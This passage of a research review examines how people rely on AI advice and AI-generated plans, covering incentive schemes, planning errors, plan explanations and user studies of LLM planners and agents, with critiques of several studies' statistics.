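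People without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, they rated the always-right adviser as making fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to reject one argument but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. In the first experiment, where people received feedback, they rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most still took its advice in the last conversation.

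The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers. Everyone received feedback, so the experiment does not test whether feedback is necessary. The model's success rate in the fifth conversation was 90% when it had been right four times and 55% when it had been right twice. For human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason for the smaller difference is that human advisers often did not know why their assigned answer was right. They made a false claim in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for a right answer, compared with 5% for the model, and poor reasons may reduce the trust an adviser gains by being right.

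In the first conversation of that experiment, before the model had a track record, 83% of the people who disagreed with it were persuaded to agree. This suggests that people start by trusting a chatbot and need evidence of its mistakes to trust it less. However, all five conversations took place in one session. Nobody in the first three experiments earned more for a right answer, so people with more at stake might have been harder to persuade.

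### Paying people for their own answers

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a larger bonus for right answers made people accept fewer wrong ones. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that the usual payment scheme encourages over-reliance, because a right answer earns the same whether the person worked it out or copied the AI. In their model, a person who wants to do as well as possible accepts the advice when

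P(AI) ≥ P(person) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

P(AI) is the chance the AI is right, and P(person) is the chance the person would be right alone. The other terms are the cost of the effort, the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and the effort of working out the answer feels like losing 0.6 pence. The last term is then 0.1, so a person who would be right 80% of the time accepts the advice of an AI that is right only 70% of the time. They already know exactly how accurate the AI is, so telling them more about this would not help. An explanation could help by reducing the effort, as the drawn paths did in the large mazes.

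Holstein and colleagues tested whether a bonus for independent answers would correct this. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw the AI's label and its confidence, but no explanation, then either accepted the label or chose from 16 categories themselves.

| Payment scheme | Any right answer | Extra for a right answer of one's own | Accepted the AI's label | Accuracy |
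|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | None | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, only when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer labels, but accuracy hardly changed. The paper reports the small changes in accuracy as highly significant, with t values of 5 and 6. With 60 people in each group, differences of about a tenth of a standard deviation should give t values of about 0.5. The way participants were weighted seems to have greatly inflated the sample size used in the test. The drop in acceptance is still large enough to be convincing.

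The fixed bonus was too generous according to the study's own model. Someone who is right 80% of the time and counts the effort of answering as a 0.6 pence cost gains 4.2 pence on average by answering alone, but only 3 pence by accepting the label of an AI that is never wrong. Consistent with this, on pictures where the AI did better than people, participants accepted its label 29.7% of the time with the bonus, compared with 73.4% under the standard scheme.

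Some participants also chose to answer for themselves and then entered the AI's label to collect the bonus. Independent answers that matched the AI's were more common with the fixed bonus (45.4%) than under the standard scheme (17.3%). Some of these people had reached the same answer on their own, but others wrote that they had entered the AI's label for the money. The actual drop in reliance was therefore smaller than the drop in the table.

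The targeted bonus looks more promising. On pictures where people did better than the AI, accuracy was 57.3% with the targeted bonus and 49.9% under the standard scheme, though this comparison has the same statistical problem. People also found the targeted bonus more demanding and completed fewer pictures.

Both bonuses pay people for redoing the AI's work rather than checking it. Someone who studied an explanation carefully, found it sound and accepted the advice would lose the bonus. A scheme that rewarded checking would have to pay people for rejecting wrong advice and for accepting right advice after examining it, but it is hard to tell whether someone examined the advice or accepted it blindly.

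### A series of cases and a plan

Experience with an AI may also change how well people work with and without it. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring several effects separately.

Suppose a doctor who has never used an AI reads 70% of scans correctly. With an AI's help, the doctor reads 78% correctly at first, but only 74% after months of use. The immediate effect is a gain of 8 percentage points, the habituation effect is a loss of 4, and the overall gain is 4. Suppose the AI then breaks down and the doctor reads only 67% correctly alone. Wang and Baiocchi call this 3-point loss from the original 70% the skilling effect.

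A trial that switches the AI on and off at random from scan to scan would give misleading results, because earlier advice affects how the doctor reads later scans without it. Experiments that show each person several kinds of explanation risk the same problem. Kayser and colleagues may have reduced it in their X-ray study by presenting each kind of explanation as coming from a different AI system.

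In all these studies, one case affects the next only by influencing the person. A doctor who accepts bad advice about Monday's scan may be warier on Tuesday, but that decision doesn't change what Tuesday's scan shows. Researchers can therefore present the cases in any order, as Spillner and colleagues did with their students, and score each answer separately.

Each action in a plan changes the situation for those that follow. Suppose an AI tells a delivery driver to refuel, collect a parcel from a depot and take it to a distant village. If the driver skips the refuelling, the van may not reach the village, so the last instruction is no longer good advice, even though neither the instruction nor the driver's trust has changed. The driver could instead refuel near the depot, which departs from the AI's plan but still gets the parcel delivered. Feedback is also harder to interpret than it is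 for separate decisions, because a late delivery doesn't show which action caused it.

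## How a plan differs from a classification

The delivery driver's round is a small planning problem. Planning is the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions. A planner starts from a model of the surroundings, an initial situation, the available actions and a goal (Sarwar, 2025, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*). It returns a sequence of actions that should lead to the goal.

### Two ways for a plan to fail

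In the simplest version, classical planning, the planner knows everything relevant, nothing changes unless someone acts, and each action has one certain result. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment, and anything not on the list counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which add facts to the list or remove them:

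new state = old state − facts removed + facts added

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions are true when its turn comes and all the goal's facts are true at the end.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a standard puzzle in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. The robot has three kinds of action.

| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts removed |
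|---|---|---|---|
| Move from one room to another | The robot is in the first room | The robot is in the second room | The robot is in the first room |
| Pick up a ball | The robot and ball are in the same room; the gripper is free | The gripper holds the ball | The ball is in the room; the gripper is free |
| Drop a ball | The gripper holds the ball; the robot is in the chosen room | The ball is in that room; the gripper is free | The gripper holds the ball |

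Suppose the next action in a plan is to move from room 1 to room 2, but the robot is in room 3. The action's precondition is false, so the robot cannot carry it out. Anyone who follows the plan to that point can see that it fails.

A plan can also fail when every action is possible. In one of the puzzles, the robot starts in room 1 with balls 1 and 3. Ball 4 is in room 2 and ball 2 is in room 3. The goal is to have ball 1 in room 1, balls 2 and 3 in room 2, and ball 4 in room 4. A language model produced this plan, which works:

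1. Pick up ball 3 with the left gripper.
2. Move to room 2.
3. Pick up ball 4 with the right gripper.
4. Drop ball 3.
5. Move to room 3.
6. Pick up ball 2 with the left gripper.
7. Move to room 2.
8. Drop ball 2.
9. Move to room 4.
10. Drop ball 4.

Without steps 5 to 8, the robot delivers ball 3, goes straight from room 2 to room 4 and drops ball 4 there. It can carry out all six remaining actions, but ball 2 is still in room 3. Someone who checked the steps one at a time but never compared the result with the goal would approve the plan.

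### How errors accumulate over twenty steps

Longer plans have more chances to go wrong. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each is right with probability 0.95 independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the plan. The probability that all the steps are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An adviser that labels 95% of cases correctly would seem very good, but a planner that gets each step right 95% of the time would fail on almost two in three plans of about 20 steps.

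Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show how long a plan can be before its chance of success falls to a given level:

number of steps ≈ ln(chance of success) ÷ ln(accuracy per step)

At 95% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls below one half at 14 steps. At 99%, it does so at 69 steps.

Unless errors in different steps are independent, we can infer very little about whole plans from the accuracy of single steps. Suppose a planner misreads the map in 5% of plans and gets every step wrong in those plans and every step right in the rest. Then 95% of steps are right, and so are 95% of plans. Or suppose every 20-step plan contains exactly one mistake, which is equally likely to be in any step. Each step is still right 95% of the time, but no plan works.

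In practice, errors tend to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that language models made an error in 3.1% of reasoning steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of those that followed an error. If those rates held throughout a 20-step plan, about 53% of plans would be error-free. If the same number of errors occurred independently, about 51% would be. Clustering of this size therefore hardly changes how many plans are error-free, but the flawed plans contain more errors on average.

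Sinha and colleagues found a cause of such clustering. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and had the models add its number to a running total. This required no planning or knowledge of facts. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected this way. Among the models that answered directly, even the best one's accuracy on the whole sequence fell below 50% within 15 turns, although it almost always got the first step right. So a person who approves a good plan still can't be sure the AI will carry it out correctly.

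If someone catches and fixes half of the wrong steps before they do damage, the error rate in the 20-step example falls to 2.5% per step and the chance of success rises from 0.36 to about 0.60.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, consider a more realistic case where an error does not ruin the plan immediately. In their illustration, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an unfixed error has a 5% chance per step of becoming fatal. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of fixing the error, about 60% survive. The person reviewing the plan can make some of these repairs.

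### Why the reliance measures need changing

RAIR and RSR cannot count most repairs. Raees and Papangelis list eight combinations of right and wrong for the first answer, the advice and the final answer. The two ratios use only the four in which exactly one of the first answer and the advice was right.

With plans, much of what matters can happen in the other four. Suppose a person's plan leaves out ball 4 and the AI's plan leaves out ball 2. Both plans fail, but the person notices that the AI's plan lacks a trip for ball 2 and adds it. The pair has solved a problem that neither solved alone, but neither ratio includes this success. Two wrong plans can each contain parts worth keeping, unlike two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question, which are identical.

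Two correct plans can also differ in length. The robot could have picked up ball 3, fetched ball 2 from room 3, dropped both in room 2, and then taken ball 4 to room 4. That takes nine steps instead of the AI's ten. Someone who thought of this plan and then switched to the AI's would have made things slightly worse, but RAIR and RSR would not count the switch because both plans work. Chen and colleagues defined a correct plan from their conventional planner as the shortest one. By that standard, the AI's ten-step plan is wrong even though it puts every ball in the right room.

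*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with an AI assistant for everyday tasks such as booking flights, rated plans on a five-point scale. A plan scored 1 if it did not cover the task's requirements, 3 if it had a wrong action, 4 if it had a missing or wrong detail, and 5 if it was complete. The assistant's work still counted as correct if it included harmless extra actions, such as another search for flights.

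Its measure of trust was less flexible. Participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan, and the researchers counted trust as justified only if the plan scored 5. Trusting a plan with one missing detail therefore counted as the same mistake as trusting one that ignored the task. Treating the two alike is reasonable if the missing detail is the account that should receive the money, but not if the user can easily supply it later.

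People can also accept part of a plan. Someone who keeps nine steps out of ten has neither accepted nor rejected the advice as a whole. In the same experiment, some participants could add, delete, edit or split steps before the assistant began, and some could approve, correct or replace each action as the assistant worked.

One solution is to score each step separately. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) did this for fact-checking. They split each claim into three smaller ones, for example that a certain trade agreement is a treaty, that it extends the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization belong to it. They measured how accurately people judged each part and how much people relied on the AI's overall verdict. This works because a person's judgement of one part does not change whether another part is true.

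Rejecting one step of a plan can make a later one fail, as skipping the refuelling did for the driver. Someone who rejects only step 7 of the robot's ten-step plan, the return to room 2, still accepts nine correct steps, but the robot stays in room 3 and cannot drop ball 2 in room 2.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring which components a person accepts, or how much the person edits the AI's output. Both would show how much of a plan someone used, but not whether they used the right parts. For example, swapping the left and right grippers throughout the robot's plan changes six steps without affecting where the balls end up, whereas deleting just step 7 makes the plan fail.

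They also propose judging reliance by its outcome. People who rely on the AI have relied appropriately if they reach their goal and over-relied if they miss it. This measure allows for there being several good plans and for people using only part of a plan. But a sensible plan can fail through bad luck, so Fok and Weld's objection to grading single decisions by their outcomes applies here too.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the outcome of a plan may also take days or weeks to appear. The mistake behind a failure may lie far back in the plan. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. The error that led to the failure typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run, and the failure typically became visible about two-thirds of the run's length later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but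 the agents rarely acted on it.

The exact figures depend on how the researchers looked for errors. They had a language model read the records and identify the earliest fault that contributed to each failure, which favours early steps. They also studied only failed runs, so the figures do not show how often an early error is harmless.

### When every step has a good reason

An AI could give a true reason for every step in the six-step plan that leaves out ball 2. The robot picks up ball 3 because that ball belongs in room 2, and it goes to room 4 because ball 4 belongs there. These reasons are true of the puzzle and may also be faithful to how the planner chose the steps. But none of them mentions ball 2, so someone could check them all and still not know why the plan fails.

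A mistaken starting point can have the same effect. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how AI agents store an early mistake and build on it, producing work that is consistent but wrong. A treatment plan for the wrong disease, for example, could include a sound reason for each drug and each test.

To reveal such a failure, an explanation has to compare the end of the plan with the goal. Chen and colleagues gave people explanations that did this, such as that the plan did not move ball 2 to room 2. However, the researchers wrote these explanations and already knew which plans were wrong. A planner that could detect this error could also have fixed the plan, so users are least likely to get such an explanation from the planner when its plan is wrong.

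### Why this action, and why not another?

Other explanations of plans respond to questions from the user. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people videos of three planning problems and collected 168 questions about the plans. People most often asked why the plan included a certain action (75 questions). They also asked why it used one action instead of another at a certain point (35) and why it left an action out (17). Most of the other questions were about order or timing.

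The researchers classed 90% of the questions as contrastive, meaning questions about why the plan does one thing rather than another. This figure depends partly on interpretation. When someone asked why an action was in the plan, the researchers assumed the alternative was leaving it out, but the person may have had a different alternative in mind.

The preconditions give a simple answer to some of these questions. The robot returns to room 2 in step 7 because it has to be in the room to drop ball 2 there in step 8. But this explanation does not show that returning was the best choice.

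Krarup and colleagues therefore answer contrastive questions by making a new plan:

1. The user asks a question, such as why the robot goes to room 2 first rather than room 3.
2. The system turns the user's alternative into a constraint, in this case that the robot must visit room 3 first.
3. The planner solves the problem again with the constraint.
4. The user compares the two plans and can ask another question.

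Here the planner could return the nine-step plan, and the user would see that their own idea was better. If the user instead asked why the robot picks up ball 4, the constraint would forbid that action and no plan could reach the goal, so the action must be necessary. Most of the written reasons in earlier sections only supported the AI's answer, but this kind of explanation can show that the answer was poor.

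The method works only if the user thinks of the right question. Someone who has not noticed that ball 2 is missing has no reason to ask why the robot never visits room 3. The method also assumes that the user and the planner agree on the goal and on which actions are available. Finally, an alternative may exist even when the planner finds none, because, as Sarwar warns, a planner can fail to find a plan for some complex problems that have a solution.

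### Where the user's model differs from the planner's

People may object to a good plan because they are missing a fact about the problem. In an example from *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), a robot must tuck in its hand before it moves. The tucking step seems unnecessary to a user who does not know this. The explanation supplies the missing precondition, so the user can see that the plan would not work without that step.

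This approach is called model reconciliation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as a change to the user's model of the problem that makes the planner's best plan the best one in the user's model too. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), an empirical study with the same title as the 2017 paper, describes explanations that make the fewest changes needed, since the user may also be missing many facts that don't affect the plan. It also describes explanations that correct only the user's beliefs about actions in the plan. These let the user see that the plan would work, but the user may still think a different plan would be better.

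To choose the right correction, the system needs a good estimate of what the user believes. The method also assumes that the planner's model is correct. If the planner's map shows an open door that somebody has since locked, an explanation that matches the map could give the user a false belief. A user who knows about the lock should correct the planner instead.

### Which goals conflict?

Sometimes no plan can achieve everything the user wants. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match each take up the evening, so the parent cannot do both.

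A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although each smaller subset can be achieved by some plan. Here the only minimal conflict is {C, M}. The parent can cook or go to the match, but not both. No plan can achieve all three goals either, but {S, C, M} is not a minimal conflict because cooking and the match still conflict when shopping is removed.

(The formula in the paper gives the conflict as {{C}, {M}}, which would mean that cooking and the match are each impossible on their own. This appears to be a misprint. By the paper's own definition, it should be {{C, M}}.)

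A minimal correction is a set of goals that the user can drop to make the rest possible, with no goal dropped unnecessarily. The parent has two minimal corrections, {C}, which drops cooking and leaves shopping and the match, and {M}, which drops the match and leaves shopping and cooking. Dropping only shopping does not make the other two possible. If the parent's current plan includes the match and they ask how they could find time to cook, the system can reply that they would have to drop the match.

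A minimal correction must remove at least one goal from every minimal conflict. If shopping also clashed with the match, the parent could drop the match alone or drop both cooking and shopping. The number of conflicts can grow very quickly. Fouilhé and colleagues built a task with 19 goals that had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections, so a system has to select or summarise what it shows.

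The conflict does not determine which goal to drop. In the example, the match is worth 3 points to the parent, cooking 2 and shopping 1. Dropping cooking leaves goals worth 4 points, while dropping the match leaves goals worth 3, so the parent should go shopping and then to the match. A parent who valued cooking above the match should drop the match instead. Fouilhé and colleagues did not give these values to the planner or to the system that produced the explanations, so neither could determine which plan was better for a particular parent.

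## What user studies of AI planners have found

Chen and colleagues used their puzzles about the robot with two grippers to test whether explanations help people judge plans. They recruited 30 people online and showed each person eight plans, two from each of four planners. One planner was Fast Downward, a conventional search program whose plans were always right. The other three used the language model GPT-4o, and half of their plans were right. The first gave only a plan, the second added an explanation, and the third revised its plan at the participant's request.

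People rated their trust in the planner from 1 to 7 after reading a plan, and again after learning more about it or seeing it revised. They also accepted or rejected each plan, and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones.

| Planner | Plans that were right | What people had seen when they accepted or rejected | Judged correctly, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | All | The plan | 1.76 |
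| GPT-4o | Half | The plan | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o with explanation | Half | The plan, whether it was right, and why | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o with revision | Half | The plan and a revised version | 1.38 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations made people better at judging plans (p = 0.020 compared with GPT-4o alone), and that the correctness of the plans mattered most for both judgement and trust.

### An explanation that gave away the answer

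The third column of the table suggests a simpler reason for the first result. People who read one explanation learned that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 from room 4 to room 1, so they knew the answer before deciding. With GPT-4o alone, people learned the answer only after deciding. The message "This plan is wrong" might have raised the score just as much, so the gain can't be attributed to the explanation.

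It is odd that the score was not higher, because anyone who believed the message would have judged both plans correctly. The averages fit 29 people rather than 30, which would mean 51 correct judgements out of 58. If so, people disagreed with a correct verdict seven times, even though agreeing would have earned them money.

The comparison with Fast Downward can't show that a better planner makes people better judges, because all of Fast Downward's plans were right and participants only had to accept them to judge correctly. Their score of 1.76 out of 2 is therefore an acceptance rate of 88%. Someone who accepted every plan without reading it would have scored 2 with Fast Downward and 1 with GPT-4o. The difference between 1.76 and 1.52 was also not significant (p = 0.071).

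The 1.52 for GPT-4o alone is probably the most useful figure. It means people judged 76% of its plans correctly, when guessing would give 50%. If they accepted GPT-4o's correct plans as often as Fast Downward's, they rejected about 64% of its wrong ones just by reading them.

The trust ratings are also hard to interpret. Explanations did not significantly change trust, but each person saw one right plan and one wrong plan with an explanation. If the explanations raised trust in the right plan and lowered it in the wrong one, the average would stay the same.

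Revision seemed to raise trust slightly. People picked one of two lines in the plan, GPT-4o rewrote the plan from that line on, and average trust rose from 4.12 to 4.45. With GPT-4o alone, it fell from 3.97 to 3.85. Neither the ratings nor the accuracy differed significantly between these two conditions, but Chen and colleagues warn that letting people revise plans may raise trust without improving the plans. That is plausible, but people gave the second rating for GPT-4o alone just after learning whether the plan was right, and half the time it was wrong. The paper does not describe any such feedback for revised plans.

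People trusted Fast Downward much more than GPT-4o, rating them 5.68 and 3.97 before learning whether the plan was right. The reported effect sizes imply that the test treated each person's two ratings as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The gap is probably large enough to be real anyway, but it may partly reflect what people had learned from the planner's first plan before rating its second.

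A fairer experiment would have all participants decide at the same point. One group would see only the plan, another the plan and a verdict, and a third the plan, the verdict and the reason. Comparing the last two groups would show the effect of adding the reason.

It would also need explanations that a real system could produce, since Chen and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. A search program plans a route for a rover that must drill at three sites near the Moon's pole within 24 hours. Scientists can ask a language model about the route, and it answers by looking up the program's results or running the program again, for example with the drill sites in a different order. Krarup and colleagues use a similar method to answer questions about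 alternatives.

On a set of sample questions, 90.9% of the assistant's answers were faithful to the planner's output, a far higher share than when the same language model had no access to the planner. The test did not measure whether the answers helped scientists choose better routes.

### How well language models plan now

Chen and colleagues set GPT-4o's accuracy at 50% to approximate what earlier studies had found. The best language models have improved a great deal since then. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several models on 360 newly generated problems from eight domains, including block-stacking problems with plans of more than 1,000 steps, and checked every plan with a validation program. They also replaced all the names in the problems with random strings to see whether the models relied on familiar words.

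| Planner | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The conventional planners used far less computing power and are still much better at finding the shortest plan. But a language model no longer has to be the unreliable planner in an experiment. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems, including very hard versions of the gripper puzzle. Fast Downward, which never failed in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, solved 7 within the five-minute limit.

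Small models are much weaker. In *GAVEL* (2026), two of them produced working plans for 21.8% and 41.2% of long tasks. These rates rose to 55.4% and 76.4% when a program reported each failure and the models tried again.

A better planner changes what human checking is worth. Suppose a planner is right 98% of the time, and people accept 88% of its right plans and reject 64% of its wrong ones, as estimated above. They would judge about 87% of the plans correctly, while someone who accepted everything would judge 98% correctly. For every bad plan they caught, they would reject about nine good ones. That may be a fair price if a bad plan could wreck a rover, but not if it drops a ball in the wrong room. (In practice, people would probably accept more plans from a planner that was so often right.)

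For puzzles like these, a program can check whether the plan works, so nobody needs to read it. Human judgement matters more when the goal is stated only in ordinary language.

### Plans for bank transfers, alarms and holidays

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 248 participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant wrote a plan and then turned each main step into an action, such as a currency exchange. About half the participants could edit the plan and about half could supervise the actions, in every combination, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Participants saw no separate explanation, but the plan itself described what the assistant was going to do.

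After the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. These are the results for the group that could neither edit plans nor supervise actions:

| Task | Plan quality (1 to 5) | Trusted the plan | Outcome was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
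| Set an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

(The trust figures for the first three tasks follow from the share of people whose trust the paper counts as justified.)

People in the two groups that could not edit plans trusted them about 87% of the time, whether the plans were flawed or good. The researchers think the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

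Some of this trust was more reasonable than the paper's scoring suggests. The researchers asked about the outcome but scored the answers against the quality of the plan. The plan for the credit card bill was imperfect, but it led to the right result 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for the trip to Japan was complete, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who trusted that plan were nearly always wrong about the outcome, but the researchers counted their trust as justified.

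The flaw in the currency plan was easy to miss. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both in a single step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one of the exchanges. The tutorial had explained this rule, but someone who forgot it would find nothing missing from the plan. An explanation that reminded people of the rule, as in model reconciliation, might have helped.

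The three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that people in a pilot study had considered riskiest. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a flawed plan from the effect of higher stakes.

### Repairs that helped and repairs that did damage

Giving people control over the plan or the actions made no significant difference to the overall share of correct outcomes.

| | Assistant acts alone | User supervises the actions |
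|---|---|---|
| User cannot edit the plan | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

Editing improved some results and worsened others, which the averages don't show. Some people who could edit the currency plan split the faulty step in two, and the share of correct outcomes rose from 0% to about 12%. But editing lowered the average quality of all three good plans and of the television repair plan. For the alarm plan, the share of correct outcomes fell from about 92% to 78%.

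Supervising the actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where people could reject an itinerary that did not fit. Correct outcomes rose from about 5% to 22%, so most people still failed to correct the mistake. The researchers conclude that supervising actions helps more consistently than editing plans. The results partly support this, but supervision significantly improved outcomes only in the Japan task.

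People who took part in both stages reported more mental effort, and those who could edit plans were less confident in them. Neither form of control made people's trust match the quality of the plan or the outcome more closely.

In 717 cases the final plan was complete and correct, but the assistant still acted wrongly in 235 of them, mostly by filling in a wrong detail or failing to produce a usable action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. With this assistant, that assumption would have been wrong in about a third of the cases where the plan was correct. The assistant used GPT-3.5, an old model, and newer models should follow their plans more reliably. Someone who accepts an AI's diagnosis does not face this problem, because the AI takes no later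 actions that could differ from the diagnosis.

### Asking people to examine the plan

If a plan is convincing on its own, one remedy is to make people question it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people who reviewed AI plans for writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Each plan after the warm-up had six steps. The researchers planted an error in three of the five plans (a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps), and each error carried over into the draft.

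One group had to choose a step and say what the AI must have assumed in including it. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". The study counted people as over-relying if their written feedback missed the planted error.

The group that looked for assumptions over-relied least, and the group that considered a change over-relied most (p = 0.008 for the difference). Neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked, so this test does not show that the question about assumptions worked better than asking nothing, even though it "most effectively reduced overreliance" according to the paper's summary.

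A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the group that just clicked, although the simple averages show the opposite. It also reverses which tasks people found harder, possibly because the researchers coded the outcome backwards. If so, this analysis would favour the question about assumptions over asking nothing.

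People thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, but those who answered it caught the fewest errors. As with explanations of labels, people's preferences did not reliably predict what worked.

Showing people more of an agent's work does not always help them oversee it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who saw a long display of the agent's steps, with summaries, missed small errors that had large effects. Other displays that focused on the steps gave useful context, but also gave people reasons to rely on the agent when they should not have. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), based on interviews and observations with 12 people, found that users could describe checking an AI's work less carefully but did not always notice when they were doing it.

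### Choosing goals through conversation

Participants in the study by Fouilhé and colleagues chose activities for a plan, rather than judging one as in the other studies. They had 19 family activities to fit into a day, such as basketball training, a piano lesson or a drink with friends, and could choose which to include. Each activity was worth between 1 and 3 points, and the best possible combination was worth 27. People had 15 minutes and earned a bonus of up to £5 for a high score. They could see whether a combination was possible, but not the plan that achieved it.

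All participants could ask which goals conflicted and what they would have to give up. One group chose from a fixed list of questions and got answers from a template. The other group typed questions to a language model, or clicked on questions it suggested, and got conversational answers. The same program worked out the conflicts for both groups.

| | Templates | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65 | 66 |
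| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached 27 | 9 | 10 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

People found the conversation significantly more helpful, but it did not significantly improve their scores. By a simple calculation, its effect on the average score could be anywhere from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 1.8. People also asked half as many questions, though one question to the language model could cover several activities.

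In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversation benefits people who use it more. More motivated people may also have asked more questions and tried harder, although that would not explain why the pattern appeared in only one group.

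The suggested questions may be the most useful part of the design. In a pilot study, people struggled to think of questions. Once the language model offered suggestions, people in the conversation group took 62% of their questions from them. A common one was whether any other goals could be added without giving up the current ones.

The study cannot show whether people would have noticed a wrong explanation. The program had worked out the conflicts correctly in advance, and the researchers did not measure how accurately the language model put them into words. They did check how it classified 100 of the questions, and it got 91 right. Both groups had explanations, so the study does not measure the effect of having them. Fouilhé and colleagues rely instead on an earlier experiment, which found that explaining conflicts was more effective than giving no explanation.

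### Which differences from classification have been measured

Researchers have measured some of the ways relying on a plan differs from relying on a label. Other proposed differences rest on argument or on tests of AI systems without human participants.

| Difference | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| People can repair bad advice or spoil good advice | Measured in *Plan-Then-Execute* |
| An agent may not do what the approved plan describes | Measured in *Plan-Then-Execute* |
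| People can use explanations to choose between goals that conflict | Measured by Fouilhé and colleagues, without a group that had no explanations |
| An early mistake is harder to catch because its effects appear later | Argued |
| A good reason for every step can hide a missed goal | Argued |
| Seeing an alternative plan helps people reject a bad one | Argued |

None of these experiments gave people both a labelling task and a planning task with the same kind of explanation. The measured differences therefore show only that plans allow new kinds of success and failure, not that explanations are more or less persuasive for plans than for labels. People often trust wrong labels too when given written reasons for them, so high trust in flawed plans is not in itself a difference between the tasks.

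The argument about good reasons for every step matters most for designing explanations, and it would be easy to test. Participants could see the robot's plan that leaves ball 2 behind, accompanied by a true reason for each step, a comparison between the plan's final state and the goal, or no explanation.

*Waypoint* (2026) points out that earlier research looked separately at which plans people prefer, whether plans help them carry out a task, and whether agents follow them. People do not reliably prefer the plans that help them most. *Waypoint*'s own study follows a plan through to the finished code, measuring how programmers rate it, what they change, and whether those decisions appear in the code.
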